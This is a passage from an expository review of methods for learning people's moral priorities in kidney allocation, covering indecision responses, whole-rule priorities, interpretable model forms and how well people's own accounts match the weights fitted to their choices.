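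Distinguishing conflict from indifference barely changed how fast the software learned the weights, so a single "cannot decide" option may be enough for that purpose. The software could also estimate the thresholds along the way, instead of being given them in advance, with little loss of speed. Forced answers did better only at the highest thresholds, where the simulated people were undecided about most questions. That result depends on people who are almost always undecided still giving well-behaved answers when forced, which seems unlikely.

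These gains are large, but we should expect smaller ones with real people. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise, whereas real people may say "cannot decide" to save effort. The software also used active learning to pick questions, aiming for a useful mix of decided and undecided answers. Random questions might produce fewer informative reports. Most importantly, the software used the right model of when people are undecided, but the survey by McElfresh and colleagues suggests that no single model is right for everyone. Software that treated each coin flip as a close call would learn the wrong weights for the 11 people who seemed to flip coins when the patients were far apart.

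In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how hard real indecision is to predict. Using data from the second survey, they trained four open-weight language models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, then tested them on the remaining ten. Before training, the models never chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the questions where the person had chosen to flip. The models saw the two patients but not who was answering, so they could not learn that one person flips coins constantly and another never does. A model fitted to one person might do better.

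It therefore seems worth offering the option but not relying on it alone. If someone can't decide, a survey could ask why, then ask which patient they would pick if they had to. That would keep the forced answer and mark it as forced, and having to give a reason might discourage people from using the option to save effort. Dickerson and colleagues wrote reasons that could serve as a starting list: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or the person needs more information. They tried these only on language models, which rarely picked any of them.

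### Priorities about the whole rule

The second assumption fails when a priority concerns the pattern of decisions, and letting people decline to answer does not help with this. For example, someone may want two regions to get equal shares of the available kidneys. Which region should get the next kidney then depends on where the others went, and a question about one pair of patients doesn't include that information.

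Flanigan and Si call a priority inseparable if it favours one option under some ways of deciding the remaining cases and the other option under different ways. "Longer life is better" is separable, because it favours the same patient whatever happens elsewhere. They define three priorities that are not:

- Proportionality: each group should receive a target share of the benefits. A rule loses points equal to the squared gap between each group's actual and target share.
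- Egalitarianism: nobody should do too badly in the long run. A rule scores according to the average benefit of whoever does worst under it.
- Equal treatment: cases that differ only in something like a patient's race should come out the same way. A rule scores the share of such matched cases in which it does this.

This example adapts one of theirs. Two kidneys become available, and for each there is one northern and one southern patient, otherwise alike. The person deciding cares mostly about an even split between the regions (weight 0.9), but lives in the north and slightly favours northern patients (weight 0.1). There are four possible rules.

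| First kidney | Second kidney | Even split? | Share going north | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| North | South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person is asked about the first kidney alone. Sending it north raises the score by 0.95 if the second kidney goes south, but lowers it by 0.85 if the second goes north. Someone who knows nothing about the second kidney and gives both possibilities equal weight will lean north, because that raises the score by 0.05 on average. The same reasoning applies to the second kidney. Each answer is acceptable on its own, since sending that kidney north is part of one of the two best rules. But a model fitted to both answers sends both kidneys north and scores 0.10, when either of the best rules would have scored 0.95.

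More questions of this kind would not help. The wish for an even split favors both options equally, so it cancels out and only the preference for the north shows in the answers. If the person did not care about an even split, they would still lean north, by 0.5 instead of 0.05. The stronger leaning would make their answers more consistent, but a Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish a weak preference from careless answering. Flanigan and Si prove that, in general, when a priority cancels out on every question, no number of comparisons can determine its weight, which could be anything from zero to just under 1. This is true even if the researchers already know that the person has the priority.

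Some priorities about the whole rule don't cancel out completely in a person's answers, but the model fitted to those answers can still be wrong. Suppose the person's only priority is that 60% of kidneys should go north and 40% south. With two kidneys, the closest split is one each. But they would mind both going south more than both going north, so they lean north on each question. The fitted model again sends both kidneys north.

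The proof assumes that the person treats all ways of deciding the remaining cases the same, but real people may not. Someone who believes that hospitals already neglect the south might choose the southern patient every time, and a fitted model would wrongly represent this as a simple preference for southern patients. The person's answers contain evidence about the priority, but researchers could use it only if they knew what the person was assuming about the other cases.

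No one knows how often this happens with real people. A model that scores patients one at a time would give race and gender zero weight for the kidney interviewees who wanted them ignored. Some of these people might still object if the resulting rule gave very few kidneys to one group, but their answers to single comparisons wouldn't reveal this. Researchers could find out by asking about overall outcomes, such as whether people would prefer a rule that sends both kidneys north or one that splits them between the regions. In the example above, the two rules score 0.10 and 0.95, so the answer would be clear. Flanigan and Si conclude that researchers need richer questions than single comparisons to learn such priorities, but they leave the design of those questions to later work.

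### Asking for the priorities first

What they do propose is to ask people to name their priorities in words, and to use comparisons mainly to find out how much each one matters. They call this priority-aware learning. It could work as follows:

1. The person describes how the rule should and should not behave.
2. Researchers turn each priority into a formula that scores whole rules, like the ones for an even split and the share going north.
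3. The person answers comparisons and explains the answers. If an explanation brings up a new priority, it joins the list, and the researchers reinterpret the earlier answers in light of it.
4. Software finds the weights that fit all the answers, including "cannot decide". Each answer narrows the possible weights in the same way that one answer put a dependent's worth between 3 and 8.3 life years.

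The resulting model would consist of considerations the person named, which should make it easier for them to check. It would also handle the 60–40 example correctly, because it would represent the split as a target share rather than as a simple preference for the north.

The second step is the hardest. "Save as many people as possible" could mean that a rule's score is the share of cases in which it saves the larger group, or that a rule scores zero unless it does so every time. A rule that fails in one case out of 1,000 scores 0.999 on the first reading and zero on the second, and the person may not know which one they meant. Flanigan and Si suggest keeping several readings open and asking the person more questions when the difference would affect a decision.

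They also expect people to mention their most important priorities without much prompting. The kidney interviews only partly support this, because interviewees didn't bring up some features until the interviewer mentioned them. Interviewees also tended to slip into recommending a policy, which makes their choices harder to model but would be useful here.

However, naming a priority does not reveal its weight. The person in the north–south example could say they want an even split, and single comparisons would still not show whether its weight was 0.9 or 0.1. The person would have to state the weight, which people find difficult, or compare whole rules. Flanigan and Si have not tried the procedure on people. Wojtowicz and colleagues did test their text corrections on people, but those concern the reasons for individual choices, not the overall pattern of a rule's decisions.

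## Fitting a model that the person can read

Researchers can fit many kinds of model to the same answers, and they have to choose the kind beforehand. Their choice limits what the fitting can find. A list of weights, for example, can't show a threshold, however many questions the person answers. The choice also determines what the person will have to judge later, such as a column of numbers, a flowchart, a ranking or a set of graphs. Whatever the form, the person can read the model only if its features mean something to them. The kidney researchers chose named features in advance, while Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model find and name the dimensions.

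### Weights

In the linear model from the earlier example, the person sees a short list of weights, one per feature. Researchers usually fit this model by logistic regression on the differences between the two patients' features.

The model gives every extra unit of a feature the same weight, regardless of the patient's other features. It therefore cannot represent the view that a second dependent matters less than the first, or that extra years matter more to a patient who is raising children. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that several studies have modelled people as maximising a linear score without testing whether people decide that way. They suggest that someone who reasons with thresholds may not accept a linear score as a description of their decisions, even if it predicts those decisions well.

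### Decision trees

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. The first question might be whether patient A has any dependents, and the next can depend on the answer, so trees work well when a feature matters only in some cases. They also handle thresholds well, because each question compares a feature with a cutoff. The person can trace any decision from top to bottom.

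Trees are bad at representing steady trade-offs. If a person gives 0.1 points to every life year, a tree can only approximate that straight line with steps. A single cutoff at 10 years treats 11 years and 25 years as the same, and every further cutoff makes the tree larger. When Cousins and colleagues printed one participant's tree, they showed only its top three layers.

A tree that takes both patients' features as inputs can also contradict itself by choosing the patient on the left both before and after the two patients swap places. One way to avoid this is to have the tree score each patient separately and then compare the scores. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, built scoring trees to train software agents from people's comparisons of the agents' behaviour. Their algorithm adds cutoffs until the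 tree reaches a maximum size, then prunes it. It applies a fixed penalty for every endpoint of the tree, so it keeps a larger tree only if the fit improves enough to outweigh the penalty. People can read the result as a diagram or as written rules.

### Ordered priority rules

An ordered priority rule, which researchers call lexicographic, ranks the features by importance. The person compares the two options on the most important feature and chooses the better one. If the options are equal on that feature, the person moves to the next. The person sees this ranking, which suits people who can say which features matter more but not by how much.

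How a person ranks features can depend on the values of more important features. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, describe someone planning a holiday who cares most about leaving now instead of next month. If the trip has to be next month, the means of transport comes second, and they would rather drive than fly. Researchers draw such rules as lexicographic preference trees. If every branch has the same order, the tree is just a list. Otherwise its size can grow exponentially with the number of features, so a rule with many exceptions quickly becomes unreadable. Allen, Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models*, built a prototype that shows users these trees over several rounds.

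Ordered rules cannot express a trade-off. A rule that puts dependents first chooses the patient with two dependents and 5 years to gain over the patient with no dependents and 15 years to gain, and would do so even if the second patient stood to gain 50. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that this does little harm when the options differ substantially on each feature, but is unreasonable when the differences are marginal. A rule that puts life years first would choose a patient who would gain 15 years over a patient with three dependents who would gain 14. An ordered rule also treats close calls and easy ones the same unless researchers add some source of error to it.

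The difference between weighing and ranking is partly a matter of degree. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system in which language models propose theories of how people choose and test them in online experiments. In one series of experiments, people chose between products using yes-or-no ratings from experts of differing reliability. The best theory weighted each expert by their reliability raised to a power that could differ for each participant.

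Suppose three yes-or-no features have importance 3, 2 and 1. A power of 0 turns the weights into 1, 1 and 1, so the person just counts the features in favour of each option. A power of 1 gives an ordinary weighted sum. A power of 3 gives weights of 27, 8 and 1. Each feature then outweighs all the less important ones combined, so the model makes the same choices as an ordered rule. A linear model can therefore imitate an ordered rule if its weights fall steeply enough. But the person reading it would see three numbers and might not realise that the last two matter only as tie-breakers.

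### Editing each feature before adding up

Cousins and colleagues propose a model that still adds up features but doesn't assume that every unit of a feature counts the same. First, an editing rule turns each feature of each patient into points. The rule can ignore the feature, apply a threshold, make additional units count for less, or leave the feature as it is. The model then adds up each patient's points and compares the totals.

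In the earlier example, patient A had two dependents and 5 years to gain, and patient B had no dependents and 15 years to gain. If the person counts only whether a patient has any dependents, and gives 0.8 points for that, A's score falls from 2.1 to 1.3 while B's stays at 1.5. A's score minus B's goes from 0.6 to −0.2, so the probability of choosing A falls from 0.65 to 0.45 and the model now predicts B. Other editing rules shift the prediction again.

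| Editing rules | Score of A | Score of B | P(choose A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 per dependent, 0.1 per life year | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Dependents ignored | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 for having any dependents | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| The same, but life years after the tenth count half | 1.3 | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 for any dependents, and life years count double for patients who have them | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.57 |

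In the last row, the effect of one feature depends on another, as it did for some of the kidney interviewees.

### The axioms behind the formula

Cousins and colleagues did not simply assume this form. They start from five axioms about the probability that a person chooses one option over another, and prove that the two-stage form follows. In plain words, the axioms are:

1. Order of presentation doesn't matter. If the person chooses A over B with probability 0.65, they choose B over A with probability 0.35.
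2. The probability of choosing A over C depends only on the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C, and changes smoothly with them.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there could be another patient whom the first would beat with exactly that probability.
4. If two features of a patient change, the effect of both changes together follows from the effect of each change alone.
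5. A weaker version of the fourth axiom sets aside certain condition features, such as whether the patient has dependents. The effects of two changes need to combine in this way only when neither change involves a condition feature.

The third axiom is a technical condition that cannot hold exactly in data like these, because four features with three values each allow only 81 different patients, too few to produce every probability. Cousins and colleagues think many people would want a decision rule to satisfy the first three axioms. They don't expect the last two to hold for everyone, or even for one person all the time.

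Together, the first three axioms imply that there is some scale on which preferences add up. In the Bradley–Terry model, that scale is the logarithm of the odds. If the person chooses A over B with probability 0.65 and B over C with probability 0.65, the score differences are 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so the person chooses A over C with probability 0.77. Preferences can add up like this only if every patient has a score and the choice depends on the difference between the two scores. Under the fourth axiom, we can turn patient B into patient A by changing one feature at a time and adding up the effects. The score is therefore a sum with one term for each feature:

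score of A = h₁(a₁) + h₂(a₂) + … + h_d(a_d)

P(choose A) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here a₁ to a_d are patient A's feature values, and each h is the editing rule for one feature. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. The axioms don't determine which curve to use. But if the person also chooses among three or more patients, and adding a patient never changes the ratio between the others' chances of being chosen, then σ can be the Bradley–Terry curve.

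Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets the editing rules depend on a condition feature c of the same patient:

score of A = h₁(a₁ given a_c) + h₂(a₂ given a_c) + … + h_d(a_d given a_c)

The model could then have one rule for life years when a patient has dependents and another when the patient has none. If nothing depends on a condition feature and every editing rule is a straight line, the formula reduces to the linear model, so the two-stage model can express anything the linear model can.

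### What the person sees, and what the model still misses

The software learns how many points to give each value of each feature, rather than searching through a menu of named rules. The points can only rise or only fall as the value increases. The person sees a small graph for each feature. A flat line means the feature has no effect, a jump means a threshold, and a curve that levels off means additional units count for less. If a feature's effect depends on a condition feature, its graph has several lines.

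This flexibility means the software must estimate more numbers from the same answers. With four features of three values each, a linear model has four numbers, while the two-stage model has eight, or about 20 with a condition feature. Cousins and colleagues allowed at most one condition feature per person and added a small penalty that pulls the lines for that feature's values closer together.

Because points must either always rise or always fall as a feature increases, the model can't represent a preference for a middle value, such as preferring to give the kidney to a patient of normal weight over one who is underweight or obese. Researchers could lift this restriction, but the graphs might then pick up more chance patterns in the data.

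A harder limit is that the model edits each patient's features without looking at the other patient. Some interviewees did otherwise, by ignoring differences they thought small. For example, someone might go by life years, unless the difference is less than three years, in which case they go by dependents. Here are three patients:

| | Life years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
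| Y | 12 | 1 |
| Z | 14 | 0 |

This person chooses X over Y and Y over Z based on dependents, because the differences in life years are small. But they choose Z over X, because a difference of four years is too large to ignore. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, since X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. The second axiom rules out such patterns. The person may want them ruled out on reflection, but then the model describes an improved version of how they decide.

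Editing rules have similar trouble representing simple counting. A person who counts the features in favour of each patient gives one point to the patient with more dependents, whether the difference is one or two. An editing rule can't do that, because if going from no dependents to one is worth a point, and going from one to two is worth a point, then going from none to two has to be worth two.

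### How well each form predicts

Cousins and colleagues tested the models on answers from the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues. After removing the recurring scenarios, they had about 383 answers from each of 15 people in the first study and about 330 from each of 40 people in the second. They also simulated five deciders, who each answered 1,000 comparisons using rules reported in the kidney interviews. One gave points for having more life years to gain, having any dependents and having waited more than six years, then added random noise. Another used an ordered rule with a threshold on dependents, and a third counted features. For every decider, real or simulated, they fitted each model to a random 70% of the answers, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

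| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated deciders (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression (linear weights) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The comparison did not include an ordered priority rule. The model labelled Bradley–Terry, which scored 0.90, 0.78 and 0.77, used a neural network to compute its scores. The linear Bradley–Terry model from the earlier example appears in the table as logistic regression.

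The two readable models that add up points predicted real people's choices at least as accurately as the unreadable ones, though the decision tree did worse. The two-stage model was hardly more accurate than plain weights. Cousins and colleagues report that the two had comparable accuracy for every participant, not just on average, so the editing rules didn't greatly improve the predictions for anyone.

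This is somewhat surprising, given that half of the kidney interviewees applied a threshold or otherwise transformed a feature. The questions may be part of the reason. Patients in the first study had zero, one or two dependents, so only two in nine random pairs compared one dependent with two. Those pairs most clearly distinguish a threshold on having any dependents from a constant weight per dependent, and even there another feature may have decided the choice. A wider range of values would give more chances to detect thresholds.

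The tests on simulated deciders show that the model can pick up such rules when they are present. It beat logistic regression by 0.04 on average, and it failed to beat the alternatives only for the decider who simply counted features. But the test favored the model, because the interviews that supplied the simulated rules also helped to motivate the model. The simulations also left out condition features, so we don't know how reliably the software can recover a known rule in which one feature changes the effect of another.

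The two-stage model may have a practical advantage when there are few answers to learn from. In the range of 10 to 100 answers, it needed fewer than the alternatives to reach high accuracy, most clearly for the simulated deciders. This matters because most people who want a model of their priorities will answer far fewer questions than the participants in these studies did.

### What the extra detail looks like for one person

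Cousins and colleagues show the models for one participant in the first study, P4. The two-stage model correctly predicted 78% of P4's test answers, logistic regression 76% and a decision tree 70%. The models represent P4's decision process rather differently.

| Pattern in P4's choices | Two-stage | Logistic | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents and drinking matter most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past crimes hardly matter | Yes | Yes | No |
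| Life gained matters only if the patient has no dependents | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first dependent matters much more than the second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thresholds on life gained and drinking, for some numbers of dependents | Yes | No | No |

A hospital committee would learn much more from the two-stage column than from the logistic one, but nobody seems to have asked P4 whether any of it was right. Cousins and colleagues reanalysed answers from an earlier study, and they write that the readability of their models still needs testing with users. The gap of 0.02 between the two-stage and logistic models is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. P4 was also harder to predict than most people in the study, which makes it riskier to read meaning into small features of the graphs.

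The claim about life gained deserves particular caution because the software always chose a condition feature. For each real participant, it tried every feature in that role and kept the one that best predicted a set of held-out answers. The graphs for someone who treats every feature separately could therefore still show some dependence between features, although the penalty should keep it small. P4's pattern looks too strong to come only from this procedure. The decision tree found the same pattern, but it also learned from P4's answers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

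### When different models predict equally well

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the Rashomon effect, in which many models often fit the same dataset with nearly the same accuracy, especially when the data are noisy. People's answers to hard moral questions are noisy, so we should expect several quite different descriptions of a person to fit those answers about equally well.

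Rival models can be hard to tell apart, partly because they make the same prediction on most questions. In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, a weighted sum predicted 80% of people's choices and an ordered rule predicted 71%. The two made opposite predictions on only 39% of trials, and on those trials the weighted sum was right 60% of the time. Both looked like reasonable descriptions of the participants because overall accuracy mostly reflected the easy cases, on which the models agreed.

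A fitted model can show a clear pattern of weights even when the person doesn't weigh attributes against each other. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, simulated people choosing between job candidates rated on three attributes with importance 3, 2 and 1. Some used a noisy weighted average. Others picked one attribute at random, with the more important ones more likely to be picked, and decided by that attribute alone. Logistic regression gave nearly identical weights for both groups. A weight of 0.8 on dependents could therefore mean that a person always takes dependents into account, or that they sometimes decide by dependents alone.

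Atun and colleagues used response times to distinguish the two explanations. Someone who decides by one attribute should be faster when the candidates differ widely on each attribute, even if the overall difference is the same. Their laboratory results fitted the weighted average and not the single-attribute process. The participants were deciding quickly with weights the researchers had given them, so the finding may not apply to people working out their own priorities about kidneys. But it shows that other evidence can distinguish between explanations when choices alone can't.

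A threshold is also hard to tell apart from a curve that levels off. When AutoCog ran experiments with numerical ratings, it ended with two theories. In one, higher ratings brought diminishing returns, and in the other, people only checked whether each rating was good enough. Both had an average error of 0.018. Jagadish and colleagues preferred the first, partly because the threshold theory predicted a nearly even split on 54% of the pairs, compared with 20% for the other.

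They then ran a new study with predictions registered in advance. Participants chose an option with a one-point lead low on the scale over one with an equal lead high on the scale 58% of the time, as diminishing returns would suggest. This is good evidence against a straight line. However, the study tested diminishing returns only against linear, counting and ordered rules, and a threshold low on the scale would lead to the same preference. P4's graph for dependents is ambiguous in the same way. It covers only zero, one and two dependents, so a threshold at one looks much like returns that diminish quickly, and only questions about larger families would distinguish the two.

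When models tie in accuracy, the best response is probably to look for cases where they disagree. Researchers can ask the person about those cases, or show them the competing descriptions and ask which is closer to how they decide. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* notes that when many models do equally well, users can choose the one they prefer without giving up accuracy. The person's preference would be stronger evidence of what they endorse than of what they actually do. If the graphs are nearly straight lines, the person may as well see a list of weights, which is easier to check.

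Some evidence suggests that people care about this choice. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose among three imaginary AI systems with equal accuracy. One couldn't explain itself. The other two explained themselves accurately, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". A statistically significant majority preferred the last in 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and advice on moral dilemmas. For kidney allocation and self-driving cars, more than a quarter of participants said it was essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information. When participants ranked versions of the three systems, their favourite reasoned like a person, was easy to understand and could be modified.

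The survey measured what people say they want based on a one-sentence description, and the description "thoughtful, informed" is flattering. No participant saw a fitted model of their own decisions, so the results don't show whether they would recognise their own thresholds in a graph or prefer the graph to a list of weights.

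## Comparing the model with the person's own account

Researchers compare a fitted model with the person's own account by asking the person how they decided and converting the answer into numbers that can be compared with the fitted weights. Both the question and the conversion affect how well the model and the account seem to agree.

### Collecting the account

After the last session of the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues collected the ratings, rankings and written strategies described earlier. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much an increase in each feature had counted for or against giving a patient the kidney. They also answered a separate question about how they had decided the scenarios they found difficult.

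As in the kidney interviews, open questions should probably come before any list of features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked open questions first in experiments on renting homes and choosing films, then asked for weights in three formats. Participants rated how much they had cared about each of nine attributes, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and picked the one they had used most. Someone who had looked at only one attribute could say so without inventing weights for the other eight.

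Ratings are easy to give, but they don't force people to make trade-offs, as Netzer and Srinivasan (2011) point out in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*. People tend to rate everything as important, so the ratings bunch together. Dividing 100 points among the features prevents this, but it becomes difficult with ten or more features. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had the same people use both formats after choosing between schools described by seven attributes. In three studies, the percentages people gave correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.48 to 0.54, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 for ratings from 1 to 9. None of the three differences was statistically significant on its own, but all favoured percentages.

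For longer lists, Netzer and Srinivasan have people rank the features and then divide 100 points between two features at a time. Suppose someone splits the points 67 to 33 between life years and waiting time, and 71 to 29 between waiting time and drinking. Life years then count about twice as much as waiting time, which counts about 2.5 times as much as drinking. If the person is consistent, life years should count about five times as much as drinking, a split of 83 to 17. Researchers can test the account's consistency by asking the person about that pair too. A split of 60 to 40 would show that the person has no precise weights in mind, so a small gap between the account and the model would mean little.

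The wording also needs to specify a range, because "How important are dependents?" could refer to the difference between none and one or between none and six. Netzer and Srinivasan ask how valuable it would be to go from a feature's least preferred value to its most preferred. In a kidney survey, the question could be how much it matters that a patient has two dependents rather than none, compared with gaining 25 years of life rather than 5.

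### Putting both lists on one scale

Fitted weights have units, such as points per dependent or points per year, and ratings do not. Cash and Oppenheimer use a standard formula from marketing research to turn fitted weights into percentages:

share of a feature = 100 × (points for its best value − points for its worst value) ÷ (the sum of these differences over all features)

The same calculation works for the two-stage model, where the difference is between the highest and lowest values on a feature's graph. To put ratings on this scale, researchers divide each rating by the sum of the ratings and multiply by 100.

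Suppose a person's choices give the weights below. The person has also rated the four features from 0 to 10 and, separately, divided 100 points among them.

| Feature and range | Weight | Points across the range | Fitted share | Rating | Share from ratings | Share from 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained, 5 to 25 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 40% | 9 | 30% | 35% |
| Dependents, 0 to 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 32% | 8 | 27% | 40% |
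| Years waiting, 1 to 11 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 20% | 7 | 23% | 20% |
| Drinks per day, 0 to 4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 8% | 6 | 20% | 5% |

The points across the four ranges add up to 5.0, so the fitted share of life years is 2.0 ÷ 5.0, or 40%. The ratings add up to 30, so a rating of 9 becomes 30%.

These shares depend on the scenarios as well as on the person. If patients had up to four dependents and the weight stayed at 0.8, the share of dependents would rise from 32% to 48%, even though the person's priorities would be the same. An account the person gave with smaller families in mind would then look wrong.

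The shares also don't show the direction of a factor's effect. A person might say that heavy drinkers should get lower priority while the fitted model gives them slightly higher priority, and the two shares could still be identical. Researchers therefore need to compare the signs of the weights separately. A disagreement about direction is usually more worrying than one about size, unless the fitted weight is close to zero.

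Rankings contain too little information to turn into shares, so it is better to rank the fitted shares and compare the two orders. Free text is even harder to convert. Keswani and colleagues gave each feature a 1 if the person mentioned it and a 0 if not, then rescaled the scores to add up to 1. If the person in the table wrote only about life years and dependents, each would get 50% and the other features nothing. These shares would differ from the fitted ones by 14 percentage points per feature on average, a larger gap than for either of the other accounts, even though the person named exactly the two features with the largest fitted shares.

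### Scoring the agreement

Different scores can rank the same two accounts in opposite orders. Here are four ways to compare the accounts in the table with the fitted shares.

| Score | Account from ratings | Account from 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap per feature | 7.7 percentage points | 4.0 percentage points |
| Correlation with fitted shares | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Order of the features | Same as the model | Top two swapped |
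| Random pairs on which the account and the model choose differently | About 10% | About 6% |

The last row assumes that the features vary independently and that differences between patients roughly follow a bell curve. The ratings have a nearly perfect correlation because correlation doesn't depend on how spread out the numbers are. But the spread affects decisions. Suppose one patient would gain 20 more years of life, while the other has waited ten years longer and has four fewer drinks a day. The first patient scores higher under the fitted shares (40 to 28) and the 100 points (35 to 25), but the second scores higher under the ratings (43 to 30).

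Comparing the rankings is enough to show whether the person knows which features matter most. If someone will use the account to make decisions, it is more informative to measure how often the account and the model lead to different choices. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study of school choices, people's stated percentages and fitted weights led to different schools in 16% to 21% of cases.

Studies also calculate correlations in two ways, which measure different things. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person across the nine attributes, which shows whether the person knows what mattered more and less to them. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each attribute across people, which shows whether those who claim to give an attribute more weight really do. Suppose everyone knows what matters to people in general but not how they themselves differ from others. Their stated and fitted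 shares are all close to 50% for price, 30% for size and 20% for traffic, so each person's two lists agree almost perfectly. But the small departures from 50% in what people say about price are unrelated to those in their choices, so the correlation for price across people is near zero.

A perfect score is also too much to expect, because fitted weights contain estimation error. To find a realistic ceiling, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated respondents who chose exactly according to the percentages that real participants had stated, then fitted weights to the simulated choices in the usual way. The fitted weights correlated with the stated percentages at only 0.77 to 0.79. The ceiling for real people is probably lower, because the simulated respondents never made a mistake. A researcher could run the same check for one person in a kidney study by simulating someone who follows that person's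 stated weights, with a realistic amount of noise, and measuring how far the fitted weights tend to differ from the stated ones. If the person's own fitted and stated weights differed by that amount, the difference would not be evidence against their account.

Researchers can ask people to recognise their own model instead of calculating how well it matches their account. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that also included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those the researchers had fitted statistically. Including other people's models is a good safeguard, because someone shown only one plausible description of themselves may accept it even if it is not theirs.

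### How well people know their own weights

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments. When asked for reasons, people draw on theories about what would plausibly have mattered, so their explanations are accurate only if those theories happen to be right. Chen, Zheng and Zhu summarise this argument in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) and cite a 2005 experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. They interpret work by Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) and Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992) as showing that people have real but partial insight into the weights they give different factors, and that the amount of insight depends on how researchers measure it.

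The school study by Cash and Oppenheimer supports the sceptics. In the first version, 191 people made 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools, and then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.52, well below the simulated ceiling of 0.79. Familiarity with the subject made little difference, since the average for 202 parents of high-school-aged children was 0.54. The lowest average, 0.34, came from a study that tested whether giving each school an overall grade from A to F would help.

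Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge. In each of three experiments, about 240 people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, with a compulsory seven-second wait before each choice. The researchers fitted a weighted sum and several shortcuts to each person's choices. The shortcuts included going by one attribute and counting the attributes in each option's favour. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes and 0.57 in the one on films. The researchers had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

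Around half the participants in the home experiments had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving these participants out lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Someone comparing an account with a two-stage model should therefore probably trust the person more on which features mattered than on the steps.

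If people explain their choices using general theories, as Nisbett and Wilson argue, someone else with the same theories should explain those choices just as well. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each of about 210 observers all the choices made by one earlier participant and paying them for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80 for the people who had made the choices, and about 0.32 compared with 0.57 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own decisions that others can't easily work out from their choices. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the most likely source of this knowledge, but they accept that memories of similar choices could account for some of the advantage.

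The two sets of results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the correlations of 0.52 and 0.80 measure different things, as the example of price, size and traffic showed. Morris and colleagues also had 100 choices per person to fit instead of 14, and told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing. A kidney survey has some of the same advantages, with 60 or more choices per person and every feature visible in a table. However, Morris and colleagues warn that in decisions about other people, participants may not want to notice or reveal what influences them, so we should expect somewhat less accurate accounts when the features include obesity and criminal records.

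Both studies treat the fitted model as correct, so anything a person knows that the model has missed counts as the person's mistake. Marketing researchers avoid this problem by testing how well the weights people state directly predict new choices. In a study of digital cameras with 12 attributes, Netzer and Srinivasan found that stated ratings predicted choices at least as well as two methods that combined the same ratings with 21 further comparisons between partly described cameras. They note that marketing research from 1997 found much the same. Their own method, in which people rank features and divide points between pairs of them, did better still. It correctly predicted which of four cameras a person ranked first 61% of the time. Some of what looks like poor self-knowledge may therefore result from the way people are questioned.

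### The accounts of the kidney participants

Keswani and colleagues compared accounts with models for the 132 people who completed all five sessions. They measured each feature's importance with SHAP values, which show how much a feature moves a model's predictions. They measured how far these values were from each person's ratings, rankings and text. They compared four groups, split by how consistently people answered repeated scenarios and how similar their fitted models were from one session to the next.

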